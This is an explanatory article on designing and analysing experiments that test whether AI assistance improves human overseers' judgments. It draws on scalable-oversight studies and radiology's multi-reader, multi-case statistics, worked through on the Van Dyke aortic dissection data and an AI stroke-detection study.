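# Measuring whether AI assistance improves human overseers' judgments: lessons from radiology's multi-reader, multi-case studies

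## Why both the judges and the items judged matter

Scalable oversight is the area of AI safety research that looks for ways for people to supervise AI systems on tasks people cannot easily check. Someone who rates an AI system's answers to advanced chemistry questions, or approves its code, may miss a mistake. If developers train the system on those ratings, the training rewards the mistake. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) described the problem as supervising systems that may outperform their supervisors on most of the skills a task needs.

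Most of the proposed remedies give the person some help from AI. Experiments have to test whether this help makes the person's judgments of AI outputs more accurate, because industrial practice offers little evidence. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a leading AI lab using a scalable oversight method in production.

In such an experiment, a reader (radiology's word for the person who interprets the images) judges a set of cases under two or more conditions, called arms. The cases may be questions, claims, pieces of code or court files. In the unassisted arm, the reader works alone. In a debate arm, two experts or AI systems argue for opposing answers and the reader decides between them. In a consultancy arm, a single expert or AI system argues for one answer. The consultant is usually assigned the correct answer in half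 the cases, so a reader who always agrees with the consultant will be right only half the time. In a critique arm, an AI system points out flaws in the case and the reader decides how much weight to give them. Assisted review is looser: an AI system gathers evidence, highlights passages or drafts a verdict, and the reader makes the final decision.

In studies so far, assistance has not always improved judgments. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested debate and consultancy on nine tasks, with weaker language models standing in for human readers. Debate beat consultancy on all of them. Compared with no assistance, debate helped when the debaters could quote from an article hidden from the reader, but results on the other tasks were mixed. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes two studies with human readers in which extra assistance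 brought no overall gain over simply consulting the model.

### Sandwiching

An experimenter needs the right answers to score readers, but the methods are meant for tasks where nobody has them. In 2021, Ajeya Cotra proposed a way around this problem, known as sandwiching. The experimenter picks a task on which the AI system is more capable than typical people but less capable than experts. Non-experts then try to do the task reliably with the system's help and without any help from the experts. The experts check how well the non-experts did only at the end.

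Bowman and colleagues ran an early experiment along these lines, using existing answer keys instead of live experts. One task was MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions, many of them specialized. The other was QuALITY, which has questions about stories of some 5,000 words; participants had five minutes for each. They could chat with an AI assistant however they liked. Average accuracy rose from 57% unassisted to 75% assisted on MMLU, and from 49% to 77% on QuALITY. The model's best scores on its own were 66% on MMLU and 67% on QuALITY.

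Those human averages come from four people per task. Bowman and colleagues had recruited five for each, but in both groups one person scored far above the others without assistance (84% against 57% on MMLU, and 89% against 49% on QuALITY). They excluded both people because sandwiching calls for non-experts, and someone who already outperforms the model isn't one. That is a fair reason, though they acknowledge that the exclusion makes it harder to observe people whom the assistant fails to help. The two high scores also give an idea of how much readers differ, since another five recruits might have included two such people or none.

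### Random and fixed, crossed and nested

How far a result generalizes depends on which factors the experimenter treats as samples. Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2017), in *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor*, call participants a random factor when those in the study represent others who might have taken part. A factor is fixed when the conclusion covers only the levels included in the study. The study arm is fixed because someone comparing debate with unassisted work wants to know about those two arrangements. Readers are usually random because few people want a conclusion about only the particular readers recruited, and cases are usually random for the same reason.

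The same factor can be fixed or random, depending on the question. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) treats test items and prompt wordings as random but AI models as fixed, because researchers usually choose a model on purpose and have no population of models in mind. A company with five reviewers and no plans to hire more could reasonably treat them as fixed.

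Readers and cases are crossed when all the readers judge the same cases, and cases are nested in readers when each reader judges a separate set. In the table below, C marks three readers' judgments in a crossed design, and N marks their judgments in a nested one.

| | Case 1 | Case 2 | Case 3 | Case 4 | Case 5 | Case 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reader A | C, N | C, N | C | C | C | C |
| Reader B | C | C | C, N | C, N | C | C |
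| Reader C | C | C | C | C | C, N | C, N |

A nested design needs many more cases than a crossed one. In an example from Judd and colleagues, a study in which 30 participants each give 15 responses needs 15 cases if the design is crossed and 450 if it is nested.

Readers and cases can each be crossed with arm, meaning they appear in both arms, or nested in it, meaning they appear in only one. Bowman and colleagues had every participant work in both arms but drew a separate set of 100 questions for each, so their readers were crossed with arm and their cases were nested in it.

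### Counting judgments

Barr, Levy and colleagues (2013), in *Random effects structure for confirmatory hypothesis testing*, illustrate the trouble with counting judgments by imagining a pet-food company that tests two recipes on seven cats. Each day for 28 days, an employee feeds one of the cats one recipe in the morning and the other in the evening, or the reverse, and weighs what it eats. The 56 measurements average 93 grams for one recipe and 107 for the other. That would be moderate evidence for the second recipe if only the number of measurements mattered, but it is weaker because cats differ in taste and the company wants to sell to cats in general.

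An oversight experiment has this problem with both its readers and its cases. Suppose ten readers each judge the same 100 cases with an AI assistant, for a total of 1,000 judgments. If the assistant gives a persuasive but false argument on one case, most of the readers may believe it, producing up to ten wrong answers with a single cause. If one reader accepts whatever the assistant proposes, that habit affects all 100 of that reader's judgments. An analyst who uses 1,000 as the sample size treats the judgments as independent and gets a margin of error that is too small. The experiment does support conclusions about new readers and new cases, but those conclusions are based on a sample of ten readers and 100 cases.

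A study could also collect 1,000 judgments by having 1,000 readers judge one case each, with a different case for every reader. If the experimenter pairs readers with cases at random, the judgments are independent and the results extend to both populations. The analysis is also simple, because Judd and colleagues point out that each reader-case pair acts as a single unit, so the familiar tests for one random factor apply. But someone has to recruit and train 1,000 people, and nobody can tell afterwards whether a wrong answer came from a weak reader or a hard case. Each reader also works in only one arm, so the study compares arms that have different readers and different cases.

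With 1,000 readers who all judge the same ten cases, the number of judgments rises to 10,000, but for many purposes this experiment is the worst of the three. It measures very precisely how readers of this kind do on those ten cases, but it provides only ten examples as evidence of how they would do on an eleventh, and another 1,000 readers would add nothing to that. Judd and colleagues show that when the number of cases is fixed, statistical power (the probability that a study detects a difference that really exists) rises as readers are added and then levels off, sometimes far below 100%. The level it reaches depends on the size of the effect, the number of cases and how much the cases vary. Such lopsided studies are common. Judd and colleagues cite a review of research on how well people detect lies, in which the average study had 80 participants and 12 people for them to judge.

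### An old error in psychology

In 1973, the psychologist Herbert Clark named the mistake the "language-as-fixed-effect fallacy". Researchers who studied how people process language treated their participants as a sample, but treated their words as if no other words existed. As Barr and colleagues put Clark's argument, words have quirks just as people do. A difference between two lists of words may therefore come from the particular words on them. Clark proposed test statistics that allow for chance variation in both participants and words. Many psychologists thought the main one was too cautious, and the field settled on running two tests, one across participants and one across words, and trusting a result that passed both.

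Forster and Dickinson, in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, simulated experiments in which the treatment had no effect. They found that, in extreme cases, either test on its own could produce false positives at ten or more times the intended rate, which means at least 50% of the time for a test designed to do so 5% of the time. Barr and colleagues found that requiring both tests to be significant still produces too many false positives, and more of them the more the effect varies among people and items.

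Social psychologists had the same habit. They would show participants photographs of particular Black and white people and draw conclusions about reactions to the two groups, without accounting for which photographs they had chosen. In *Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology*, Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2012) showed that ignoring either the participants or the stimuli substantially biases the tests, and offered a single model that treats both as random. The psychologist Katie Wolsiefer explains that without such a model, a result extends to new participants only if they see exactly the same stimuli.

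AI evaluations often neglect variation among the human judges. In *Two Emojis of Difference*, Sadab and Sakhawat (2026) re-examined their own comparison of eight language models that summarized sentences in emojis. Three raters had scored all eight models on 290 sentences, a fully crossed design with 6,960 judgments. With raters treated as a fixed factor, the models differed significantly (p below 10<sup>-16</sup>). With raters treated as a random factor, they did not (p = 0.76), because the raters disagreed about the models more than the models differed from one another. Three raters give a test very little power, so the second result doesn't show that the models are equally good. But the ranking depends on who was on the panel, and dropping one rater changed the winner in two cases out of three. Sadab and Sakhawat calculate that a reliable ranking would take 27 raters on the same sentences,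 and that with three raters no number of sentences would be enough.

Radiology has the same problem, since both radiologists and patients vary. A typical study, according to *Roe and Metz identical-test simulation model for validating multi-reader methods of analysis*, has 4 to 10 radiologists rate 25 to 100 diseased cases and a similar number of healthy ones. Statisticians call this a multi-reader, multi-case (MRMC) study. Since the 1990s they have had methods that account for variation among both readers and cases, chiefly Dorfman-Berbaum-Metz and Obuchowski-Rockette.

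### What cancels and what does not

Large differences among readers or among cases do not by themselves spoil a comparison of arms. In Barr and colleagues' example, a cat with a big appetite eats more of both recipes, so its appetite cancels out when the company subtracts the amount eaten of one recipe from the amount eaten of the other. But if a cat happens to prefer the second recipe, that preference remains in the difference.

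The table below applies this to two readers who judge the same two cases in both arms. Each entry is an invented percentage chance of a correct judgment. Reader A is 20 points better than reader B, and case 1 is 30 points easier than case 2.

| | Unassisted | Assisted, same benefit everywhere | Assisted, benefit depends on the case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reader A, case 1 | 80 | 90 | 70 |
| Reader A, case 2 | 50 | 60 | 80 |
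| Reader B, case 1 | 60 | 70 | 50 |
| Reader B, case 2 | 30 | 40 | 60 |
| Average | 55 | 65 | 65 |

If assistance adds ten points for every reader on every case, the estimated benefit is ten points whichever readers and cases the experimenter draws. Reader A's skill and case 2's difficulty are main effects. They raise or lower scores equally with and without assistance, so taking the difference removes them. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) recommends the same pairing for tests of AI models, using the same items in every condition and analyzing the differences item by item.

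In the last column the average benefit is again ten points, but both readers do ten points worse with assistance on case 1 and 30 points better on case 2. This is an arm-by-case interaction. An experimenter who drew two cases like case 1 would conclude that assistance does harm, and one who drew two like case 2 would conclude that it adds 30 points. Adding a thousand readers would not correct either conclusion. The effect of assistance can also vary between readers. If it did nothing for reader A and added 20 points for reader B, the average benefit would still be ten points, but the result would depend on which readers took part (an arm-by-reader interaction).

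Main effects cancel only if the same readers and the same cases appear in both arms. In the experiment by Bowman and colleagues, the same readers took part in both arms but the questions differed, so one set of 100 questions may have been easier than the other. In the worst case, where every question is one that all the readers get right or all get wrong, the draw of questions would give the difference between arms a standard error (the typical size of a chance error) of roughly 6.5 percentage points. An error of that size could explain a gain of five points, but not the gains of 18 and 28 points.

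When the measure is accuracy, the effect of assistance will almost inevitably vary somewhat between cases. If readers already get a case right 95% of the time, assistance can improve their accuracy by at most five percentage points, but there is much more room for improvement on a case that nearly everyone gets wrong.

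## The radiology method worked through on a study of aortic dissection

An aortic dissection is a tear in the inner wall of the body's largest artery. Blood enters the tear and forces the layers of the wall apart, which can kill within hours. In 1993 Carolyn Van Dyke and colleagues presented a study of two kinds of magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) for finding dissections: spin-echo MRI, which produces still images, and cine MRI, which produces a film. Five radiologists read both kinds of scan for 114 patients, 45 with a dissection and 69 without. They rated every scan from 1 (definitely no dissection) to 5 (definitely a dissection).

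The ratings are public, and statisticians have long used them to demonstrate MRMC methods. The two arms are the two kinds of MRI, and every reader and every case appears in both. The calculation would be the same if the arms were unassisted and AI-assisted reading.

### From 1,140 ratings to ten AUCs

Some radiologists give a 4 or a 5 more readily than others, so a simple count of correct calls would confuse skill with caution. The usual measure in radiology, the AUC, avoids this because it depends only on how a reader ranks patients. For each pair of one patient with a dissection and one without, the reader scores a point for rating the patient with the dissection higher and half a point for rating them equally. The average score over all 45 × 69 = 3,105 pairs is the reader's AUC. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Statisticians call this version the empirical AUC because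 it is calculated directly from the ratings, without fitting a curve.

Smith, Hillis and Pesce (2023), in *MRMCaov*, the guide to a free software package for MRMC analysis, list the AUC of each radiologist in each arm:

| | Cine | Spin-echo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reader 1 | 0.920 | 0.948 | 0.028 |
| Reader 2 | 0.859 | 0.905 | 0.047 |
| Reader 3 | 0.904 | 0.922 | 0.018 |
| Reader 4 | 0.973 | 0.999 | 0.026 |
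| Reader 5 | 0.830 | 0.930 | 0.100 |
| Mean | 0.897 | 0.941 | 0.044 |

All five readers did better with spin-echo images. Reader 5, the weakest with cine, gained the most and accounts for nearly half of the average difference. Reader 4 already did so well with cine that little improvement was possible. Only reader 5's difference is statistically significant on its own (p = 0.023).

*Multireader sample size program for diagnostic studies* (Hillis and Schartz, 2018) reports a difference of 0.044 for the group as a whole, with a 95% confidence interval from -0.00036 to 0.088. The p-value is 0.0517, just above the usual 5% threshold. The interval is more informative than the p-value because it runs from almost no difference to one that could matter a great deal to patients. The study therefore doesn't establish whether the advantage is negligible or important.

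### Dorfman-Berbaum-Metz: a score for every patient

The ten AUCs show how the readers vary but not how the result would change with different patients, because each AUC combines all 114 patients into one number. According to Chakraborty's *DBM method background*, researchers in the 1980s dealt with this by splitting the cases into a few small subsets, computing an AUC for each and looking at the spread. To measure a reader's consistency, they had to have the reader reread some or all of the cases. The estimates were so rough that one follow-up study arrived at negative variances, which are impossible.

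In 1992 Donald Dorfman, Kevin Berbaum and Charles Metz published a way to get a number for every patient. It relies on the jackknife, a general technique that leaves out one observation at a time. For one reader in one arm, the steps are:

1. Compute the AUC from all N patients (here 114).
2. Leave out patient k and compute the AUC from the other N - 1.
3. Calculate the patient's pseudovalue: N × AUC - (N - 1) × AUC without k.

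Suppose a reader has an AUC of 0.920 and rates one patient with a dissection above 70% of the healthy patients, counting ties as half. Leaving this patient out raises the AUC to 0.925, because 70% is below the reader's average of 92%. The patient's pseudovalue is 114 × 0.920 - 113 × 0.925 = 0.355. If the reader instead rates a patient with a dissection above every healthy patient, that patient's pseudovalue is about 1.13. Pseudovalues can therefore fall outside the AUC's range of 0 to 1, but their average over all 114 patients is exactly the reader's empirical AUC.

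After repeating the steps for every reader in both arms, the analyst has 1,140 pseudovalues in place of ten AUCs. An analysis of variance then splits the variation among them into parts. The model for each pseudovalue is

pseudovalue = mean + arm + reader + case + arm-by-reader + arm-by-case + reader-by-case + arm-by-reader-by-case + error

Arm is a fixed factor, and every term that involves a reader or a case is random. When each radiologist reads each scan only once, the last two terms cannot be separated.

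The analysis gives a mean square for each source of variation, a measure of how much the averages differ along that factor. Chakraborty's *Significance Testing using the DBM Method* works them out for the Van Dyke data. Four of them matter for comparing the arms:

| Source | Mean square |
|---|---|
| Arm | 0.54676 |
| Arm-by-reader | 0.06282 |
| Arm-by-case | 0.09985 |
| Arm-by-reader-by-case | 0.03997 |

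Even if the two kinds of MRI were equally good, the mean square for arm would not be zero. Chance would have supplied some readers who happen to prefer one kind and some patients whose tears happen to show up better on it. The arm-by-reader mean square measures the first kind of chance and the arm-by-case mean square measures the second. Both also contain the leftover noise, so adding them counts that noise twice, and the analyst subtracts the three-way mean square once to correct for it:

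F = MS(arm) / [MS(arm-by-reader) + MS(arm-by-case) - MS(arm-by-reader-by-case)]

For these data, F = 0.54676 / 0.12270 = 4.46, so the observed squared difference between the arms is about four and a half times what would be expected from chance alone.

### The objection to pseudovalues

Analysis of variance assumes that observations are independent once the model has accounted for arm, reader and case. Pseudovalues violate that assumption because each one is calculated from the whole data set. The score of a patient with a dissection depends on how the reader rated all 69 healthy patients, so one unusual healthy patient can shift the scores of all 45 patients with dissections. The statistician Stephen Hillis, who later repaired much of the method, accepted that it works but held that it lacked a firm statistical foundation.

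Chakraborty, in *Obuchowski Rockette (OR) Analysis*, replies that for the empirical AUC, a pseudovalue does measure performance on one patient. This is true in a meaningful sense, because the pseudovalue for a patient with a dissection equals the reader's AUC plus a fixed multiple of the difference between the share of healthy patients the reader rated lower than that patient and the AUC. The pseudovalues are still only approximately independent, because patients with dissections are all compared with the same healthy patients.

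This defense applies only to the empirical AUC. Many studies fit a smooth curve to the ratings and use the area under that curve, in which case the pseudovalues may not average to the AUC. Hillis, Berbaum and Metz (2008) give an example from the Van Dyke study in *Recent Developments in the Dorfman-Berbaum-Metz Procedure for Multireader ROC Study Analysis*. With fitted curves, the study's two arms have mean AUCs of 0.911 and 0.952, but the raw pseudovalues average 0.920 and 0.951. Using the raw pseudovalues therefore shrinks the gap between the arms by about a quarter and gives a p-value of 0.26. Shifting the pseudovalues so that they average to the fitted AUCs lowers the p-value to 0.13.

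Hillis and his co-authors simulated data under 144 sets of conditions in which the arms did not truly differ, so a test at the 5% level should find a difference 5% of the time. With the empirical AUC, the original 1992 procedure found one 4.1% of the time on average, and a revised version found one 5.3% of the time. Treating pseudovalues as independent therefore distorts the error rate only slightly, at least for data like those in the simulations.

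### Obuchowski-Rockette: a model of the AUCs themselves

Nancy Obuchowski and Howard Rockette took a different route in 1995. Their model describes the ten AUCs directly:

AUC(ij) = mean + arm(i) + reader(j) + arm-by-reader(ij) + error(ij)

The subscript i stands for the arm and j for the reader. The reader term is a radiologist's general skill, and the arm-by-reader term is how much more or less than average that radiologist gains from one of the arms. The error is the difference between a reader's AUC on these 114 patients and the AUC that the same reader would average over many such groups. Some of it arises because a radiologist may rate the same scan differently on another day.

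In an ordinary analysis of variance the errors would be independent. Here they cannot be, because all ten AUCs come from the same patients. If the group happens to include many obvious dissections, all ten will be too high together. The model allows for this with three covariances, which measure how strongly two errors tend to move together. Hillis and Schartz give these estimates for the Van Dyke data:

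| | Pair of AUCs | Estimate | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error variance | an AUC with itself | 0.000802 | 1 |
| Cov1 | same reader, different arms | 0.000347 | 0.43 |
| Cov2 | different readers, same arm | 0.000344 | 0.43 |
| Cov3 | different readers, different arms | 0.000239 | 0.30 |

The jackknife can supply these numbers too. Each time the analyst leaves out a patient, all ten AUCs change a little, and those that tend to rise and fall together have a high covariance. Other estimation methods make little difference here. The DeLong method, which is specific to the empirical AUC, gives p = 0.0512 instead of 0.0517.

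A high Cov1 makes the estimated difference between arms more precise, because errors shared by a reader's two AUCs cancel when one is subtracted from the other. Smith and colleagues illustrate this by analyzing the Van Dyke ratings as if each arm had used a separate set of 114 patients. The estimated difference stays at 0.044, but its standard error rises from 0.021 to 0.030 and the p-value from 0.05 to 0.15.

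### The F statistic and its degrees of freedom

With J readers, the test statistic in the form now in use is

F = MS(arm) / [MS(arm-by-reader) + J × max(Cov2 - Cov3, 0)]

The mean squares now come from the AUCs instead of the pseudovalues. With two arms, the numerator is J/2 times the squared difference between the arms, or 2.5 × 0.0438² = 0.00480. The arm-by-reader mean square is half the variance of the five differences in the right-hand column of the first table, or 0.000551.

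A paired t test on those five differences would use only these two quantities. It would not account for the chance that the patients in the study happen to favor one arm. If many of the 45 dissections were of a kind that shows up poorly on film, all five radiologists would gain more from spin-echo images than they would with other patients. Their differences would all be too large, but the spread among the five would not show this. The second part of the denominator adds the missing uncertainty, which is 5 × (0.000344 - 0.000239) = 0.000525. The denominator is then 0.001076, and F is again 4.46.

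Hillis added the "max" to the formula. Two readers' errors should be at least as closely related within an arm as across arms, so Cov2 should not be smaller than Cov3. But the estimate of Cov2 is sometimes smaller, and without the "max" the denominator would then be too small or even negative. In *Roe and Metz identical-test simulation model for validating multi-reader methods of analysis*, Hillis finds that negative variance estimates occur at an appreciable rate when two arms are nearly identical. He notes that another widely used method, by Brandon Gallas, has the same test statistic without the "max".

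To turn F into a p-value, the analyst also needs its degrees of freedom, a measure of how much information went into the estimate of noise. Obuchowski and Rockette originally used (I - 1)(J - 1), where I is the number of arms. For two arms and five readers that is 4, the same as for a paired t test. This made the test far too cautious. Chakraborty once ran it on 2,000 simulated studies with no true difference, in which about 100 false positives would have been normal, and got none. He told Hillis, who suggested another formula:

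df = [MS(arm-by-reader) + J × max(Cov2 - Cov3, 0)]² / {MS(arm-by-reader)² / [(I - 1)(J - 1)]}

With this formula, the simulated false positives came to 5%, as they should.

Only the arm-by-reader mean square in the denominator is estimated from five readers, though the old rule treated the whole denominator that way. The covariances are estimated from 114 patients, and the newer formula treats them as known, so the test has more degrees of freedom when they make up a larger share of the denominator. In the Van Dyke study, the whole denominator is 1.95 times the arm-by-reader mean square, so the degrees of freedom are 4 × 1.95², or about 15.3. That gives the published p-value of 0.0517. With the original 4 degrees of freedom, the same F would give a p-value of about 0.10.

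### When the two methods agree

Both methods produced an F of 4.46 because each mean square in the pseudovalue analysis is exactly 114 times its counterpart in the analysis of AUCs, and the factor cancels in the ratio. Hillis, Obuchowski and colleagues (2005), in *A comparison of the Dorfman-Berbaum-Metz and Obuchowski-Rockette methods*, found that the two methods give identical results whenever they use the same measure of accuracy, the same way of estimating the covariances and the same degrees of freedom. For example, Obuchowski-Rockette with jackknife covariances matches Dorfman-Berbaum-Metz with pseudovalues shifted so that they average to the AUCs. The pseudovalues need no shift when accuracy is measured by the empirical AUC.

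The correspondence also makes the covariances easier to interpret. Hillis, Berbaum and Metz show that Cov2 - Cov3 is the variance of the arm-by-case interaction divided by the number of cases, so it measures how much the benefit of one arm depends on the patient, for a sample of this size.

The University of Iowa laboratory that distributes programs for both methods recommends Obuchowski-Rockette in its *Software Background*, because the method's terms describe actual AUCs and are easier to interpret. Obuchowski-Rockette is also more general, because it accepts other ways of estimating the covariances and extends to designs in which not every reader judges every case in every arm. Dorfman-Berbaum-Metz is still used, for example in *A randomized crossover study of cardiologist reporting of severe aortic stenosis*, which compares cardiologists' readings with and without AI assistance.

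### Why extra readers stop helping

The Obuchowski-Rockette model leads to a formula for how precisely a study measures the difference between two arms. Start with one reader's difference, the AUC in arm 2 minus the AUC in arm 1. The reader's general skill is in both, so it cancels. What remains is the true average difference, two arm-by-reader terms and two errors. The errors are related through Cov1, so the variance of one reader's difference is

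2 × (arm-by-reader variance + error variance - Cov1)

Two readers' differences are related as well, because both come from the same patients. The within-arm pairs of errors contribute Cov2 twice and the cross-arm pairs subtract Cov3 twice, so the covariance of the two differences is

2 × (Cov2 - Cov3)

An average of J differences has a variance equal to the sum of all their variances and covariances, divided by J². There are J variances and J(J - 1) covariances, which gives

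variance of the mean difference = (2/J) × [arm-by-reader variance + error variance - Cov1 + (J - 1)(Cov2 - Cov3)]

The estimated arm-by-reader variance in the Van Dyke study is 0.000200. With the other estimates, the bracket comes to 0.001076 and the variance to 0.000431. The standard error is the square root of 0.000431, or 0.0207.

As the number of radiologists, J, grows, every term in the expression shrinks toward zero except the last, which approaches 2 × (Cov2 - Cov3) because (J - 1)/J approaches 1. Adding radiologists therefore cannot bring the variance below that value. This minimum is the arm-by-case interaction again, and only adding cases can lower it. The error variance and the three covariances are roughly inversely proportional to the number of cases, while the arm-by-reader variance does not depend on it. The table below uses these relationships to project the standard error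 for studies of other sizes.

| Readers | 114 patients | 228 patients | Unlimited patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.0207 | 0.0160 | 0.0090 |
| 10 | 0.0179 | 0.0134 | 0.0063 |
| 100 | 0.0149 | 0.0106 | 0.0020 |
| Unlimited | 0.0145 | 0.0102 | 0 |

Doubling the number of patients would have improved the Van Dyke study more than doubling the number of radiologists. Five readers with 228 patients do nearly as well as 100 readers with 114. If the true difference were 0.03, a study with the original 114 patients would miss it about 46% of the time, even with unlimited radiologists.

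With five readers, the standard error also cannot fall below 0.009, however many patients are added, because radiologists differ in how much they gain. The arm-by-reader variance is half the variance of the readers' true differences, so an estimate of 0.000200 implies that the gains of the middle 95% of radiologists span about 0.08. If the average gain is 0.044, most radiologists would gain between almost nothing and 0.08. The variance estimate is very uncertain because it comes from only five readers, one of whom differs greatly from the others.

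### Three conclusions from the same data

An analyst can also treat the readers or the cases as fixed, which removes a source of uncertainty but limits the conclusion to those readers or cases. If the readers are fixed, the arm-by-reader variance drops out of the formula. If the cases are fixed, the term J × (Cov2 - Cov3) drops out of the test, leaving the paired t test across readers. Smith and colleagues run both versions on the Van Dyke data, and the table compares them with the analysis that treats both readers and cases as random.

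| Random | Fixed | Standard error | 95% interval | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readers and cases | | 0.0207 | -0.0004 to 0.088 | 0.052 |
| Cases | Readers | 0.0187 | 0.007 to 0.080 | 0.019 |
| Readers | Cases | 0.0148 | 0.003 to 0.085 | 0.042 |

The estimated difference is 0.044 in all three analyses. It is statistically significant when either readers or cases are treated as fixed, but not when both are treated as random. With readers fixed, we can conclude that these five radiologists, on average, do better with spin-echo images of patients like these, and with cases fixed, that radiologists like these do better with spin-echo images of these 114 patients. A hospital deciding which scan to buy needs a conclusion that applies to other radiologists and other patients, and the evidence for that conclusion falls just short of significance.

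Treating the cases as fixed gives the smallest standard error but not the smallest p-value. That test estimates the noise from only five differences, so it has 4 degrees of freedom, and the effect must be larger relative to its standard error to reach significance.

P-values of 0.052 and 0.042 represent almost the same strength of evidence, so it matters little which side of 0.05 they fall on. It matters more that somebody who wanted a significant result could get one by choosing what to treat as fixed. Hillis and Schartz ask researchers to state which populations their conclusions apply to and why, and complain that published studies too often leave this out.

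The choice of accuracy measure can change the result even more. If the analyst fits a standard smooth curve to each reader's ratings instead of using the empirical AUC, the difference is 0.041 and the p-value is 0.13. This result calls for caution, partly because the fitting procedure breaks down on reader 4's nearly perfect spin-echo ratings and returns an AUC of exactly 1. If the analyst instead counts any rating of 3 or more as a positive call, sensitivity (the share of dissections that readers catch) is 82% for cine and 92% for spin-echo, with p = 0.020. Unlike the AUC, sensitivity ignores false alarms. Researchers need to choose their measure before they see the data, because the same ratings can give p-values from 0.02 to 0.13 depending on that choice.

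Treating a factor as random does not make the sample representative. Chakraborty warns that radiologists at a single hospital come to read in similar ways, and that their patients are more alike than patients from different regions. A study at one hospital therefore tends to underestimate both kinds of variation and to report p-values that are too small for any wider population.

### How many readers and cases

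Hillis and Schartz use the Van Dyke estimates to calculate how many patients a new study of the same kind would need for an 80% chance of detecting a true AUC difference of 0.05, with a 5% significance level and both readers and patients treated as random factors. The last column of the table is the number of readers times the number of patients times two, for the two arms.

| Readers | Patients needed | Total readings |
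|---|---|---|
| 3 | more than 2,000 | |
| 5 | 213 | 2,130 |
| 6 | 170 | 2,040 |
| 7 | 148 | 2,072 |
| 8 | 134 | 2,144 |

The total amount of reading hardly changes between five and eight readers, so the choice depends on whether radiologists or suitable patients are harder to find. The figures assume the same mix of patients as in the original study, so 84 of the 213 patients in the five-reader version would have a dissection and 129 would not.

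A study needs fewer patients if its conclusion only has to hold for the particular readers or the particular cases in it. With five readers, the study would need 126 patients if the readers were treated as fixed and 166 if the cases were. A study with seven readers and 148 patients has 80% power when both readers and cases are treated as random, 90% when only the readers are fixed, and 95% when only the cases are fixed. An experimenter who plans with one of the narrower analyses and then wants to generalize to both populations will have recruited too few readers or too few cases.

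The target of 0.05 is a judgment about what matters clinically, and Hillis and Schartz advise against copying the difference found in a pilot study. If a difference of 0.03 would be worth having, a study designed to detect 0.05 will often miss it. The interval from the Van Dyke data does not rule out a true difference that small.

Three readers are too few for this comparison, however many patients it includes. When the number of patients is very large, a test with three readers has little more than two degrees of freedom, so an effect must be at least about four times its standard error to count as significant. By the same formulas, power would be only roughly 60% even with unlimited patients. Hillis and Schartz recommend at least four readers, and preferably more, for any study that aims to generalize to both readers and cases. They think researchers who cannot recruit that many should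 treat the readers as fixed and present the result as a first step.

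## How radiology tests AI assistance

Researchers now also use MRMC studies to compare reading with and without AI software. Two recent studies show how researchers apply the methods and where they deviate. In both, some authors work for the company that makes the software.

### Blocked arteries in the brain

Many severe strokes begin when a clot blocks a large artery that feeds the brain. Doctors can often remove the clot if they find it quickly on a CT angiogram, a scan of the blood vessels. In *Artificial intelligence assisted detection of large vessel occlusion on CT angiography*, Nagaratnam, Mathieson and colleagues (2025) tested e-CTA, a program that marks suspected blockages.

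The readers were 21 British hospital doctors, mostly stroke specialists and only two radiologists. They read scans from 20 patients, ten with a blocked large artery and ten without. In the first session, each doctor read about half the cases with the software and the rest without it, split at random for each doctor. At least two weeks later, 12 of the doctors read all 20 cases again with the split reversed. The other nine did not return, so they read each case only once, either with the software or without it.

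For every scan, the doctors said whether there was a blockage that could be removed, answering "yes", "no" or "I need a second opinion". They also rated their confidence, made a diagnosis and chose a treatment. Nagaratnam and colleagues analyzed three of the measures with the Obuchowski-Rockette model. Specificity is the share of patients without a blockage whom the doctors cleared. The rough intervals in the last column are derived from the published test statistics.

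| | Without AI (95% interval) | With AI (95% interval) | Gain (rough 95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 0.82 (0.68 to 0.96) | 0.94 (0.88 to 1.00) | 0.12 (0.04 to 0.20) |
| Specificity | 0.75 (0.63 to 0.88) | 0.91 (0.81 to 1.00) | 0.16 (0.04 to 0.28) |
| AUC | 0.79 (0.69 to 0.88) | 0.92 (0.86 to 0.98) | 0.13 (0.07 to 0.19) |

These gains are large, but their intervals are wide, as expected with many readers and few cases. Each patient with a blockage accounts for a tenth of the sensitivity estimate.

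The AUC seems to add nothing to the sensitivity and specificity rows. If readers only answer yes or no, the empirical AUC is exactly the average of sensitivity and specificity, because readers cannot rank one "yes" above another. The published figures fit this: 0.82 and 0.75 average 0.785, and 0.94 and 0.91 average 0.925. The doctors' confidence ratings could have supplied a finer ranking.

The result also depends on how the study scores a request for a second opinion. Nagaratnam and colleagues counted it as a wrong answer. Doctors asked for a second opinion 42 times without the software and 18 times with it, and 28 of the 41 "false alarms" in the unassisted arm were such requests. Leaving the requests out shrinks the AUC gain from 0.13 to 0.08, and the gain in specificity is no longer significant (p = 0.32). Scoring a request as wrong can count asking a colleague as a false alarm, but leaving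 requests out removes the readings the doctors found hardest.

Nagaratnam and colleagues analyzed accuracy, confidence and time outside the MRMC framework. They averaged each doctor's results in each arm and compared the two sets of 21 averages with a Mann-Whitney test, which ranks all the values together and checks whether one set tends to rank higher. Median accuracy rose from 85% to 95% and median confidence from 62 to 75 out of 100, while the median time per case fell from 135 to 125 seconds.

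The Mann-Whitney test treats the two sets as if they came from different people, so it doesn't remove differences in doctors' general skill or speed, which makes a real effect harder to detect. It also doesn't account for the small number of patients in each average, so its conclusions apply only to these 20 patients. Nagaratnam and colleagues chose it because nine doctors had not read every case in both arms, but a multi-reader, multi-case analysis can handle incomplete data. In *Expanding to Arbitrary Study Designs*, Wen and Gallas (2023) fit a model with random readers and random cases to numerical measurements when readers have read different subsets of the cases. They built it to measure agreement between arms, but an analysis of reading times needs the same random reader and case terms.

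Another problem with the time result is that the published test statistic, 441, and the p-value below 0.001 that goes with it cannot be right. A statistic of 441 is the largest possible for two groups of 21, and would mean that every doctor's average with the software was shorter than every doctor's average without it. But the two groups must overlap, because the middle half of the averages runs from 106 to 146 seconds with the software and from 113 to 164 without.

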